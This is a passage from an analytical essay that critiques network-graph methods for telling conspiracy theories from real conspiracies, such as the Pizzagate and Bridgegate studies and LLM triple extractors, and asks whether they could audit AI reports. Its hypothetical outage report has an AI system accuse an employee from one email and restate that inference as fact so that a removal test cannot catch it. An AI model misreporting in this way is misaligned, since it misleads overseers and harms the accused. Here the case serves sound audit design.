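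To build supernodes, the software ranks names and common nouns by how often they occur in the triples. It takes the top word as a seed and collects every phrase that contains it. Next it finds the most frequent other ranked word in those phrases. Unless that word already belongs to another supernode, the software adds it as a second seed and collects phrases again. It repeats these steps until it reaches a word that belongs to another supernode or the maximum number of seeds.

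This search matches strings of letters, so some supernodes in the published sample of results combine terms for different things. One Bridgegate supernode contains both "authority", as in the Port Authority, and "authors". Another, for the George Washington Bridge, has "bridget kelly", an aide to New Jersey's governor, among its subnodes, presumably because "Bridget" contains "bridge".

To build subnodes, the software turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases with similar meanings close together. It then sorts the phrases of each supernode into 20 clusters. Because it uses 20 regardless of the supernode's size, it then has to prune the clusters. It deletes those that are much smaller than average, labels each remaining cluster with its most distinctive words, and merges clusters with identical labels. This left 88 subnodes for Pizzagate and 144 for Bridgegate.

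Labels could have up to five words for Pizzagate but only two for Bridgegate, and the Bridgegate setting was also stricter about adding the second word. Shorter labels are more likely to match, so more nodes get merged. Merging can join separate parts of a graph but can't split it, so these settings made it somewhat easier for the Bridgegate graph than for the Pizzagate graph to end up fully connected.

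### Labelling the edges

Two actants may appear together in dozens of sentences, with many different verbs. The pipeline looks for verbs that are unusually common in those sentences. It gives each verb v the score

score(v) = ln(P_pair(v) / P_corpus(v))

P_pair is the verb's share of all verbs in sentences that mention both actants, and P_corpus is its share of all verbs in the collection. The counts in this table are invented.

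| Verb | Uses among the pair's 120 verbs | Uses among the collection's 40,000 verbs | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hide | 6 | 40 | 50 | 3.9 |
| is | 15 | 4,800 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| shred | 1 | 1 | 333 | 5.8 |

"Is" occurs more often than "hide" in the pair's sentences, but it is almost as common everywhere else, so it scores close to zero. The last row shows a weakness of the score, which is highest for a verb that occurs only once in the whole collection. Tangherlini and colleagues describe their score as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The full version of that measure multiplies each logarithm by P_pair, which would give "hide" 0.20 and "shred" only 0.05. The pipeline handles rare relationships more simply, by dropping any that don't recur a certain number of times.

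That filter makes sense for a forum, where people repeat what matters to them. But each relationship appears only once in the outage report, so the filter would delete the whole graph. An auditor would have to switch it off or pool many reports, and pooled reports from one AI system would still share the mistakes that system makes regularly.

The label also omits who made the claim. On the Bridgegate graph, an edge labelled "pinned" runs from Governor Chris Christie to Kelly. It comes from a sentence in which a lawyer is talking about a report, commissioned by Christie's office, that put most of the blame on Kelly and a colleague. The edge shows neither the lawyer nor the report, although the software keeps the original phrase for an analyst to look up. In an audit, "Cole suspects that Reyes sabotaged the backups" and "Reyes sabotaged the backups" could produce the same edge, and the auditor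 may need to know which one the text said.

Other researchers have put different information on the edges. *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) uses a parser that represents the meaning of a sentence as a small graph, and scores each relationship from −1 for conflict to +1 for support. Each edge also has a weight that counts how often people tweeted or retweeted the relationship, so a retweet counts as much as an independent post.

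### Finding the communities

Once the graph exists, the software looks for communities, its estimate of the domains. It uses the Louvain algorithm, a fast approximate method that tries to maximize a quantity called modularity:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over all communities. L is the number of edges inside a community, d is the total number of edge-ends attached to its members, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. Q is high when communities contain many more edges than they would if edges were placed at random.

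The outage report's graph has 12 edges. Grouping the email with the staff, the infrastructure or the competitor gives the same modularity, Q = 0.490, while leaving it on its own gives 0.479. Ties and near-ties like these are common, and Louvain makes some random choices, so its communities can change from one run to the next.

Tangherlini and colleagues therefore run the algorithm many times and build a co-occurrence matrix. Each entry A(i, j) is the fraction of runs in which nodes i and j fall into the same community. The software then links every pair with A of at least 0.7, and each connected set of two or more nodes becomes the core of a community. A node outside a core joins that community if its A with any core member is at least 0.4. Such a node can belong to several communities, so this step is supposed to pick out the actants that different domains share.

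In the outage graph, Reyes, Cole and the personnel file would be grouped together in every run and form a core, and each of the other two groups would form its own. If each run breaks the tie at random, the email joins each group about a third of the time. That is below the threshold of 0.4, so the algorithm would leave the email out of all three communities. With a threshold of 0.3, the email would belong to all of them. Depending on the threshold chosen, an auditor who looked only at the communities could therefore miss the one node that connects the three groups. The removal test avoids this problem because it uses the full graph.

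### Validation against newspaper diagrams

Pizzagate has no correct version to compare a graph with. Tangherlini and colleagues instead compared their graphs with diagrams of both stories published by the *New York Times*, and with relationship labels from two trained annotators and a third person who settled disagreements.

| | Pizzagate | Bridgegate |
|---|---|---|
| Actants in the newspaper's diagram | 21 | 36 |
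| Of these, found among actants with over 50 mentions | 20 | 36 |
| Relationships in the annotated reference version | 38 | 122 |
| Relationships the pipeline extracted | 749 | 5,855 |
| Recall of the reference relationships | 83.7% | 82.9% |

The one missing Pizzagate actant was "cannibalism", which came up only four times on the forum. This is a good result, at least for actants that people mention often.

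The result for relationships is harder to interpret. Recall is the share of the reference relationships that the pipeline found. The researchers counted two phrases as a match when their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Phrases with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, so a match doesn't guarantee agreement. More importantly, the results include no figure for precision, the share of extracted relationships that are correct. Precision is arguably more important than recall here, because the method gives so much weight to a few links between domains. Most of the 749 Pizzagate relationships have no counterpart among the 38 in the reference version. Many are probably real statements from the forum, since a newspaper has to be selective in a diagram. It left out the Clinton Foundation, for example, which the forum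 discussed a lot. But some could be parsing errors, and recall doesn't measure how many.

The pipeline also leaves out the order of events, Greimas's third component. Tangherlini and colleagues describe their graphs as snapshots and leave sequencing to future work. Inconsistent dates on forum posts would make sequencing harder.

### Language models as extractors

Prompting a language model can replace most of these steps. Some researchers ask a model to fill in Greimas's roles, which gives a short list for each text. Others ask for triples, which form a graph directly. A model that is good at naming the opponent in a story may still miss half the relationships, so its accuracy on roles is only indirect evidence of how accurate its graphs are.

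The 2024 study *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* established the approach to role extraction. It used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to extract the names that fill the six roles in each of 5,342 news articles. The prompt defines the roles and allows an empty list if nobody fills a role.

Ji (2026), in *Extracting Narrative Structure from Online Labor Discourse*, applied a similar prompt to 26,104 Reddit posts and comments about work, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B. The prompt asked for four roles and offered a fixed list of labels for each. The first wording produced usable output for 3.3% of texts, the second for 46.5%, and the third, which told the model to choose exactly one label, for 90.4%. With another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, the third wording produced usable output for only 41.4% of texts.

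Output can be usable but wrong. Ji coded 180 of the texts by hand and agreed with the model on 67.5% of the labels. Agreement was 91.7% for the helper, 67.8% for the subject, 57.8% for the opponent and 52.8% for the object, or goal. Because there was only one human coder, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model's errors and how much from vague categories. The prompt may explain part of the low figure for goals. It allows "none" for the helper and the opponent but not for the object, so the model has to assign a goal even to a comment that expresses none.

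*Mapping Contested Cultural Memory* (Horvat, Koražija and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to find all six roles in 164 news articles and 753 posts on X about a disputed Slovenian holiday, the Day of Resistance Against the Occupier. Two experts rated the results for 18 articles and 30 posts from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Their average ratings for the articles were mostly above 4. They disagreed with each other about the posts, where one expert's averages ranged from 2.70 to 3.23 and the other's from 3.43 to 4.40.

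These ratings measure whether an answer looks plausible to someone who has just read it, which is an easier test than whether they would reach the same answer independently. Horvat and colleagues also ran the model with added randomness and did not test whether it would give the same roles twice. An auditor comparing graphs from before and after an inquiry would need that test, because a new edge might otherwise result only from rerunning the extractor.

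In the strictest evaluation, *Llamas Don't Understand Fiction*, Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues (2025) asked two open models with 70 billion parameters to extract the deaths in 59 amateur stories based on Greek myths, each as a triple of victim, killer and manner of death. Experts had marked 246 deaths by hand. The best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45, and the models got at most 25% of the deaths fully correct. They did best when they first wrote a summary that focused on deaths. Even then, Llama 3.1 found only 44% of the victims, although 86% of the victims it named were right. The models nearly always missed deaths that a character revealed in dialogue, and they did worse on longer stories.

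Incident reports are much plainer than short stories, and extraction seems to work far better on factual documents. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that an AI research agent had extracted from its sources, and found problems in only 2.4%. That figure measures precision and doesn't show how many relationships the agent missed. Today's models would probably also score higher on Reddit posts and fiction than GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are all well behind the current generation. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) extracts triples from AI answers as well as from their sources, so the step is feasible, and AI prose has fewer punctuation errors than forum posts. But accuracy on news, Reddit posts and myths is evidence about AI reports only by analogy, so these figures may not apply to them.

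### How one error changes the graph

An extractor can get nearly every edge right and still produce the wrong structure. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) shows this in puzzles about family relationships. The model recovered about 71% of the facts in each story, and a single missing relationship could disconnect people from the rest of the family, so no later step could work out how they were related.

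The outage graph is just as fragile. The following table shows how a single extraction error changes the result of the removal test.

| Extraction error | Pieces before deleting the email | Pieces after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Misses "the email confirms a deal with the recruiter" | 2 | 3 |
| Merges Reyes's own job with the backup job | 1 | 2 |
| Treats "the email" and "the Friday message" as two nodes, each with all three edges | 1 | 1 |
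| Invents "Reyes maintains the backup job" | 1 | 2 |

A harmless sentence such as "Reyes started the job in 2021" would be enough to cause the merging error if the software groups phrases by the word "job". Grouping Bridget Kelly with the bridge is the same kind of mistake. The opposite mistake, splitting one actant into two, makes the email look unimportant because the account still holds together when either copy is removed. Tangherlini and colleagues deliberately lean towards splitting, so their software keeps possible duplicates separate when the match is uncertain.

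Missed edges are probably the most common problem. If an extractor finds each relationship with probability 0.83, about the recall of the 2020 pipeline, and its misses are independent, it will find all three of the email's edges with probability 0.83³, or 0.57. If it finds each relationship with probability 0.71, the chance of finding all three falls to 0.36. An auditor would therefore often fail to see that the email links all three groups, even though this is explicit in the report.

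Some extraction errors change the meaning of a graph without changing which actors it connects. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists reversed relationships among its typical errors, such as recording that one place contains another when it is actually part of it. The removal test ignores direction, so its result would be the same if the extractor mistakenly recorded that Reyes hired the recruiter.

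Repeating the extraction and keeping only frequent edges helps with random errors but can also discard correct edges. *LENS* (2026), a system that builds graphs from financial news, reached a strict precision of 78.6% by keeping only edges above a frequency threshold, and reports that aggressive thresholds raise precision but lower recall. A link between two domains may occur only once in a report, so this filter could easily remove it.

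### Links that the text doesn't state

An invented edge does the most harm when it joins two domains, because the method is meant to detect unsupported links between domains. Suppose a second AI system writes a more careful report about the outages, which mentions Reyes's email, the failed backup and Northgate's product launch without connecting them. If the extractor interprets these hints as the first system did and adds "the email signals sabotage", the graph will contain a plot that isn't in the report. The auditor would then blame the second system for the extractor's inference.

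Extractors add links that a text doesn't state, sometimes because researchers ask them to. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) compared several tools on 20 posts and chose GPT-4o-mini to extract actors, actions and targets from COVID-19 conspiracy posts. They prompted the model to add actors or targets that a post strongly implies. One of the prompt's worked examples turns a remark about evidence of "lab manipulation in Wuhan" into a triple in which the Wuhan lab manipulates the virus, though the remark doesn't mention a virus. Cheng and colleagues also found that another model, Llama 3.3, sometimes extracted implied relationships that could misrepresent a post, and they recommend that people check the results. Adding implied actors is reasonable for following how a claim changes as it spreads, which was their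 purpose, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit.

Role prompts have a similar effect. Horvat and colleagues treat actants as functions that the model has to infer. In one post, Slovenia's prime minister called the holiday one of remembrance and reflection, and GPT-4o named "Forgetfulness" as the opponent. That is a sensible literary reading, but a model asked to identify an opponent may also name one in a report about a slow backup job.

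A model's background knowledge can also introduce links that the text doesn't state. Graciotti and colleagues describe a story in which Clytemnestra kills Agamemnon. Llama 3.1's summary added that she was avenging their daughter Iphigenia, and the next step extracted a triple in which Agamemnon stabs Iphigenia. Agamemnon does kill Iphigenia in the myth, but this story never mentions it. If the model's background knowledge includes many stories about disgruntled engineers, it could add a motive for Reyes in the same way.

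Such errors may matter even when they are rare. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, 1.48% of the triples were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, the largest category of error. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence. In a graph of 500 edges, 1.48% is about seven edges, and one is enough to join two domains. Some systems also add links on purpose. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) had two models check the triples extracted from a textbook, which removed 1,843 and kept 6,157. It then trained a third model to propose new relationships based partly on the shape of the graph. This is a sensible way to extend a textbook, but an auditor needs a graph of what the report states, with its gaps left in place.

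One safeguard is to require a quotation for every edge. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked whether the quoted passages appeared in the source papers. Between 6% and 8% did not, depending on how strict the matching was, but the rate fell to about 1% when passages about tables and figures were excluded. A real quotation can still fail to support the edge. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) uses a weaker check, which tests whether the subject and object of a triple appear in the text and whether the relation is on an approved list. "Reyes sabotaged the backup job" would pass if the report mentioned both Reyes and the job and "sabotaged" was an approved relation.

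A very literal extractor has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a plot that a writer insinuates without stating. Ji found that the model tended to output "none" where a human reader saw an implied opponent, such as capitalism. If a report placed the email next to the backup failure and left the directors to draw the conclusion, an auditor who accepted only stated edges would miss the implied connection.

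It seems best to keep both stated and inferred edges, label them, and run the removal test with and without the inferred ones. The original outage report would give the same result both times, since it states that the email signals sabotage. In the careful report, the email would connect the three groups only with the inferred edges included. Somebody would then have to read the passage and decide whether the writer had hinted at a plot or the extractor had wrongly inferred one.

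## Testing what holds a story together

Even a graph without extraction errors needs interpreting. Tangherlini and colleagues propose that the graph of an invented plot splits into disconnected parts when an analyst deletes the source its believers have read too much into, while the graph of a real plot stays connected. Their evidence comes from texts people wrote about Pizzagate and Bridgegate.

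### Two scandals

Pizzagate began with the hacked emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, released the emails shortly before the election. People on internet forums read them as evidence that Clinton was involved in a child-trafficking ring in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria. There was no such ring. In December 2016 a man named Edgar Welch went to the restaurant to investigate and fired a rifle inside.

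Bridgegate did happen. In September 2013, aides to New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, worked with allies at the Port Authority to close toll lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge. They did it to punish the mayor of Fort Lee for refusing to endorse Christie's re-election. The traffic jams lasted a week, and the people responsible said they had been running a traffic study. Reporters exposed the plot, a formal investigation began in 2014, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments in the case in early 2020.

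The next table compares the two collections and the graphs the software built from them. In these graphs, supernodes represent the actants and subnodes represent their separate roles.

| | Pizzagate | Bridgegate |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 17,498 forum posts | 385 news reports |
| Sentences | 42,979 | 20,433 |
| Supernodes | 24 | 134 |
| Subnodes | 88 | 144 |
| Extracted relationships | 749 | 5,855 |
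| Average links per node | 36 | 72 |
| Reported time for all actants to appear | About a month | Nearly six years |

### What the deletions did

The software found 33 core communities in the Pizzagate posts, including one about films with aliens. After Tangherlini and colleagues set aside the actants mentioned less often than average, four main domains stood out: Democratic politics, John Podesta and his brother Tony, casual dining, and child trafficking with Satanism. Another group of nodes, including "email" and "Wikileaks", connected them. Deleting the links from that group separated the four domains, and the researchers report that no other deletion did.

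The Bridgegate graph formed one connected component, meaning that a path of edges linked every pair of nodes. It stayed connected when the researchers deleted Bridget Kelly, a Christie aide and one of the main conspirators. They add that New Jersey politics would remain a single component even without the plot's relationships, because the officials involved already dealt with one another.

That is probably right, but it weakens the proposal. The graph of an invented plot among the same officials would hold together after deletion just as well, so holding together is no evidence that the plot happened. The test seems to measure whether the people in a story have other reasons to be connected.

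The two deletions were also unequal. In one graph the researchers removed a whole group of nodes built around a body of documents, and in the other they removed one person. Deleting the emails from the Bridgegate graph would have been a closer parallel, since the *New York Times* diagram of the scandal includes the question of what prompted Kelly to send a particular email. The researchers also knew WikiLeaks's role in the story when they chose to delete it. A graph with 24 supernodes allows 24 single deletions and 276 paired ones, so an analyst who can choose freely among them has many chances to find a weak point. A fairer test would use one rule, fixed in advance, to choose the node in both graphs.

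It isn't clear what the researchers deleted from Pizzagate. The paper describes removing the WikiLeaks nodes and their links. In a public article, The Conversation's *An AI tool can distinguish between a conspiracy theory and a true conspiracy* (2020), Tangherlini describes a broader deletion of the people, places, things and relationships that came directly from interpretations of the emails. To make that broader deletion, an analyst first has to decide which relationships are interpretations. If a story consists almost entirely of such interpretations, the result is almost guaranteed.

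The separation of the Podesta domain from Democratic politics is odd, because Podesta chaired Clinton's campaign and that was public knowledge without WikiLeaks. In one published close-up of the graph, the software had stored the job as a description of Podesta, with an edge from his node back to itself. If it did the same throughout, the graph was missing a true connection between the two domains before anyone deleted anything.

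### Forum posts against edited news

Some of the difference between the graphs may come from the kind of writing. The pipeline extracted about 29 relationships from every 100 sentences of news and fewer than 2 from every 100 sentences of forum posts. Reporters write for strangers, so they explain in article after article who Kelly is and whom she worked for, while forum regulars leave out what everyone there already knows, as the folklorists' model predicts. News coverage therefore states many more of the background links that keep a graph in one piece, and it would do so even if the story were false.

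The comparison can't show whether the Pizzagate graph became disconnected because people had invented the story or because they had discussed it on a forum. Tangherlini and colleagues could have separated the two effects by running news reports about Pizzagate, or forum posts about Bridgegate, through the same software. The label settings also weaken the comparison, because they made it somewhat easier for the Bridgegate graph to end up connected.

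The published counts are also hard to reconcile. The table of results lists 144 subnodes for Bridgegate, but the component that survives the deletion has 386 nodes. Adding the 134 supernodes to the subnodes gives only 278. For Pizzagate, 88 nodes with 36 links each would require 1,584 links, about twice the number of relationships that the software extracted. The main text explains neither discrepancy. The researchers may have pruned the graphs differently at different stages. Pruning could affect the result because every node that remains is a possible route around a deletion.

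They also don't report a random-graph baseline, which would show how often a graph of this size and density splits by chance. Such a baseline might well favour them. If 88 nodes really had 36 links each, placed at random, deleting a few would almost never produce four separate pieces. But this test would be too easy, because links in a text are never random. Any long text about four topics will have four dense clusters with fewer links between them, whether it is a conspiracy theory or a true account of a restaurant popular with politicians. The useful baseline would be ordinary true writing that covers several domains.

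### The outage report without its email

The outage report is small enough to work through by hand. Its graph has ten nodes, and only the email, through Reyes, the backup job and the recruiter, joins the three triangles. A simple score for any deletion is

S = nodes in the largest remaining piece / all remaining nodes

Before any deletion the score is 10/10, and deleting the email lowers it to 3/9.

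To judge whether 3/9 is unusual, an auditor can delete each of the other nodes in turn. Deleting Reyes cuts off Cole and the personnel file but leaves the other seven nodes joined through the email, for a score of 7/9. Deleting the backup job or the recruiter gives the same score. Deleting any of the remaining six nodes leaves the rest connected, for a score of 9/9. If the auditor deleted a node at random, the largest piece would have 7.8 of the 9 remaining nodes on average, so the email's score of 3/9 is unusually low.

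The auditor could also find the email without reading the report, by picking the node with the highest betweenness. This standard measure in network analysis counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. The other nine nodes form 36 pairs, and the shortest path runs through the email for 27 of them. Reyes, the backup job and the recruiter come next, with 14 each. Betweenness could also have been used to choose which nodes to delete for Pizzagate and Bridgegate.

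Now suppose the company has two more records. A server log shows that Reyes connected to the database, and the recruiter's calendar shows a meeting with Reyes. Neither record depends on the email. With these two links in the graph, deleting the email leaves all nine remaining nodes joined, and the score is 9/9.

The AI system could get the same score without any new records. It might restate its reading of the email as fact by writing "Reyes sabotaged the backup job" and "Reyes made a deal with the recruiter". These sentences produce two direct edges that don't connect to the email's node, although the email is their only basis. To catch this, the auditor has to delete both the email's node and every edge based on the email, which requires a record of each edge's source.

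| Links between the three groups | Score after deleting the email's node | Score after deleting everything that rests on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Only the email | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| The email, and its supposed meaning restated as two direct links | 9/9 | 3/9 |
| The email, the server log and the calendar | 9/9 | 9/9 |

The second method of deletion is close to what Tangherlini describes in the Conversation article, and it is better for an audit. It is harder to do well, though, because the auditor has nothing to work from when a report doesn't cite its sources.

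So far the email has been about a rented flat. Suppose instead that it is authentic and means what the report says, and that Reyes did sabotage the backups and did have a deal with the recruiter. The first graph would still have the same ten nodes and twelve edges, and the score after deleting the email would still be 3/9. A low score shows that an account depends on one source, but the account can still be true.

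A high score doesn't prove that an account is true either. The log and the calendar would keep the graph together even if Reyes connects to the database every morning and met the recruiter about a job Reyes then turned down. The nine nodes are linked mainly through Reyes. If the auditor deletes Reyes as well as the email, the largest piece has three of the remaining eight nodes. Many honest accounts of something one person did would break up in the same way, because that person is often the only thing the events have in common.

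The directors can use the test to decide where to look first. If the whole account depends on one document, they should ask Reyes what that document means before they suspend anybody.

### A month against six years

Tangherlini and colleagues' other main hypothesis is that the graph of a real plot goes on growing for longer than the graph of an invented one. They suggest that journalists and courts keep uncovering people and relationships in a real plot that nobody had mentioned, whereas the storytellers behind an invented plot supply all the evidence themselves, so the set of actants settles as soon as they agree on it. Pizzagate's actants all appeared over about a month, while Bridgegate's took nearly six years to emerge.

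According to the paper, the Pizzagate cast was stable from one month after the data collection began. But UCLA's press release, *How conspiracy theories emerge* (2020), dates the posts from April 2016, about half a year before the theory existed. It counts the month from the WikiLeaks release instead, which makes more sense. The Bridgegate archive stops in February 2018, less than four and a half years after the lane closures. The Bridgegate figure of nearly six years fits only if it includes Kelly's disclosures in spring 2019 about Walter Timpone, who had seemed minor until then, and which the researchers acknowledge their data missed. Four years is still far longer than a month, so the contrast between the two cases holds.

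The meaning of this contrast is less certain, because the length of the Bridgegate story partly reflects the speed of American courts. The actants that the news reports mention most include three people who took no part in the plot: Kelly's lawyer, the reporter who broke the story, and a former federal prosecutor whose report cleared Christie. They entered the graph because people investigated the plot and argued about it. A false accusation that reached a courtroom would also bring lawyers and witnesses into its graph for years. If nobody prosecuted a real plot, its graph might stop growing after the first article.

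Tangherlini and colleagues hypothesize that a conspiracy theory stays stable except when it absorbs a new domain, which makes it grow suddenly. QAnon, a much larger conspiracy theory that began to form in late October 2017, absorbed Pizzagate in this way, so the stability of the cast depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of the story. Bridgegate's cast also grew in bursts, when investigators found something new or a case came to court. An analyst who sees a burst of new names would therefore have to check the evidence for where they came from, because the growth curve doesn't show it.

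An AI report written in one go has no growth curve. If the directors keep questioning the system for months, new names may appear because it has opened more records or because it is inventing more of the story, and a count of names would look the same either way.

### Theories without a linking source

In *Conspiracy in the Time of Corona* (2020), Shahsavari, Tangherlini and colleagues applied their software to theories that were still forming during the pandemic. They again analyzed human writing: 14,712 posts from the forum 4chan, dated between 28 March and 17 April 2020, and 4,377 top comments from Reddit. They also collected about 50 US news reports on conspiracy theories for each day from 1 January to 14 April. The software extracted 87,079 relationships from the forums and 324,510 from the news.

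The method was largely the one used for Pizzagate. The software found 52 communities in the forum posts, the largest with 66 nodes. To assemble a possible story, the researchers started from the best-connected nodes in several communities, left out generic ones such as "people", and followed the edges to their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. They identified four main theories this way:

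- Radiation from the 5G mobile network activates the virus or helps it to spread. This theory joined telecommunications, public health and the trade dispute between the US and China, and drew on five communities.
- The virus is a bioweapon that escaped from a laboratory or that somebody released.
- The pandemic is a hoax, and the illness is no worse than flu. Believers urged one another to film their local hospitals to show that they were empty.
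- Bill Gates is using vaccination as a cover for global surveillance.

Following edges from node to node can also produce stories that nobody told. One set of nodes from six communities contained two contradictory accounts. In one, the pandemic is a hoax and little worse than flu, and in the other, the virus is a Chinese weapon that may resist vaccines. The graph alone doesn't show whether anybody believed both or whether two groups were using the same words.

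These theories joined separate domains, which supports one half of the original proposal. The other half is that a linking source holds the domains together, but Shahsavari and colleagues found none. They write that no single body of secret knowledge had yet united the theories, and they report no removal test. In *Covid Conspiracies*, Tangherlini and Roychowdhury (2020) make the same contrast. They call the WikiLeaks emails a "Rosetta stone" for Pizzagate and say that discussion of the pandemic had yet to settle on a main story. At least four invented plots therefore lacked the method's most distinctive sign of invention, perhaps because they were only weeks old. Three weeks of posts is also too little to test the hypothesis about early stability.

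Tangherlini and Roychowdhury also explain that any well-established story should appear as one giant connected component, while a collection of texts with no shared story should appear as a disconnected graph. Pizzagate was a single component too until the researchers deleted the WikiLeaks links. An auditor who sees a connected graph before any deletion can therefore infer that there is a story, but not whether it is true.

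### Comparing the forums with the news

To compare the forums with the news, the researchers divided the news reports into 101 overlapping five-day periods and drew a graph for each, keeping only actants that had also come up on the forums. The number of neighbours shared by "coronavirus" and "conspiracy theory" rose steeply between January and April. But the virus came to dominate the news in those months, so "coronavirus" would probably have gained shared neighbours with almost any common term. The researchers could have checked how much of the rise had to do with conspiracy theories by also counting the neighbours "coronavirus" shared with an unrelated term.

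They also measured how often words from each forum community appeared in the news and on 4chan, relative to random sets of 500 words. The two matched most closely with no delay between them. The random baseline is sensible, but it tests vocabulary, not how a graph breaks. The dates overlapped for only 18 days, so the result can't show whether the news followed the forums or the reverse.

The validation compared groups of actants in the news with groups from the forums. Homogeneity measures whether each news group contains members of only one forum group, and completeness measures whether members of a forum group stay together in the news. Shahsavari and colleagues report that both levelled off at about 72%, and that their harmonic mean, the V-measure, levelled off at about 80%. A harmonic mean can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines, so at least one of these figures must be wrong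 or very loosely rounded.

Even if accurate, high scores would show only that the software finds similar groupings in the forums and the news reports. The selection of reports would account for some of that agreement, because they were about conspiracy theories and the researchers had filtered them for actants from the forums. The scores wouldn't measure how many of the extracted relationships were correct. They also couldn't show that the method distinguishes real plots from invented ones, because the study included no real conspiracy.

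The journal version, *Conspiracy in the time of corona* (Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020), added a classifier that looks for actants people describe as threats, such as a mobile phone tower that is "a bioweapon". Three reviewers labelled the phrases used to train it, and their agreement with the majority vote on a sample of 100 was 0.745, 0.87 and 0.829. These figures overstate agreement because each reviewer's own vote counted towards the majority. The classifier detects fear, which people also express about real dangers.

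### A warning and a headline

Because they had studied only two cases, Tangherlini and colleagues wrote in their original paper that "it is not possible to generalize our observations" about structure to other conspiracies and conspiracy theories. They presented the single domain, the resistance to deletion and the slow growth as hypotheses, and called for tests on many more collections.

Their public statements were bolder. In the UCLA press release, Tangherlini says that stories about real conspiracies tend to survive deletions "because they're true". The Conversation article says that graphing a story's elements and connections can distinguish conspiracy theories from true conspiracies, and one of its headings is "Sturdy truth, fragile fiction". The pandemic study had appeared by then, but it had added neither a second removal test nor a second real conspiracy, so the evidence for telling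 the two kinds apart was still one case of each.

The article also proposes an early warning system that would alert authorities to dangerous stories as they emerge. Such a system may only need to detect that a story is spreading and that people might act on it, as Welch did. Judging whether the story is true would be much harder, because the system would have only days or weeks of reporting to use, and at that stage a true story may also depend on a single leak. When Tangherlini and colleagues measured how sturdy Bridgegate was, reporters had been adding to it for more than four years.

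## Whether structure tells true stories from false ones

Other researchers have looked beyond Pizzagate and Bridgegate and compared the structure of many thousands of texts. People wrote all of these texts, so the results apply to AI systems only by analogy. A bigger problem is that most of the researchers sorted the texts by who published them or by whether they allege a secret plot, and hardly any sorted them by whether they are true.

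### Conspiracy websites and mainstream ones

The largest comparison uses LOCO, short for "language of conspiracy", a collection of 88 million words from 150 websites. Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2021) started with existing lists of conspiracy and mainstream websites, then used Google to find pages on those sites about subjects such as the death of Princess Diana, chemtrails and the coronavirus. They collected 23,937 pages from 58 conspiracy sites and 72,806 pages from 92 mainstream sites.

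A page's label therefore depends on its publisher. As a check, Miani and colleagues coded 60 pages of each kind without seeing the labels. They judged 85% of the pages from conspiracy sites to be conspiratorial and 92% of the mainstream pages not to be. Neither the labels nor the check involved deciding what was true. One search term, for example, was "CIA cocaine". In 1989 a US Senate subcommittee reported that people who supplied Nicaragua's Contra rebels had trafficked drugs, and that US agencies had information about it. An accurate page about that report would still be labelled a conspiracy text if a conspiracy site had published it.

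In *Interconnectedness and (in)coherence as a signature of conspiracy worldviews*, Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2022) used the collection to test the idea, from research on contradictory beliefs, that a general belief in deceitful authorities connects separate theories. If so, conspiracy pages should mix many subjects, have low coherence individually, and resemble each other. The researchers found all three patterns. Positive numbers in the following table mean that conspiracy pages scored higher.

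| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations | Variation explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| How many other search terms each term shares a page with | +0.97 | 23.5% |
| How many other topics each topic tends to occur with | +0.30 to +0.33 | 2.2–2.7% |
| How far a few topics dominate a page | −0.29 | 1.9% |
| Similarity in meaning between neighbouring paragraphs | −0.68 | 8.0% |
| Shared vocabulary with other pages in the same group | +0.96 | 42.2% |

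The first two rows support the idea that conspiracy theories join separate domains. The network of search terms from conspiracy pages also had a larger main component and fewer separate pieces than the mainstream network. But the search terms are subjects of conspiracy theories, including the Illuminati and Pizzagate, and a mainstream article on Diana's death is unlikely to mention the Illuminati. The topics are a fairer test because software extracted them from the pages, and the difference there is only about a third as large. The threshold for linking two topics was also very low, a correlation of about 0.02 to 0.03.

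Length may explain some of the remaining difference. Conspiracy pages average 1,236 words and mainstream pages 806, and a longer page can cover more subjects. Miani and colleagues adjusted several of their comparisons for length and report that the results held in six subsets matched for topic and word count.

Even if the difference is real, an auditor might not see it in a single text. The average conspiracy page matched 1.29 of the 39 search terms, and every page matched at least one, so at least 70% of the pages matched only one. The subjects are mostly joined across the whole collection rather than within single pages.

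A link in these networks also tells us much less than an edge in an actant-relationship graph. It records only that two subjects appear on the same pages, so an article listing famous conspiracy theories would link all of them without stating any relationship between them. Miani and colleagues did not run a removal test, but their results do not fit well with the idea that invented plots are fragile. The conspiracy networks were denser, with shorter paths and more clustering, which gives a graph more routes around a deleted node. Both results could be right, because Tangherlini and colleagues studied a single theory and Miani and colleagues studied dozens. But an auditor who pooled many false reports could get a graph that is harder to break apart by removing nodes than one built from true reports.

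### Loose texts and tight stories

Conspiracy pages are less coherent than mainstream ones (fourth row of the table), which seems to contradict the picture of a false account that is too coherent. To check the measure, Miani and colleagues made artificial pages out of random paragraphs, and real pages scored 3.03 standard deviations higher. The gap between conspiracy and mainstream pages is only 0.68, so the typical conspiracy page is a bit disjointed but far from random.

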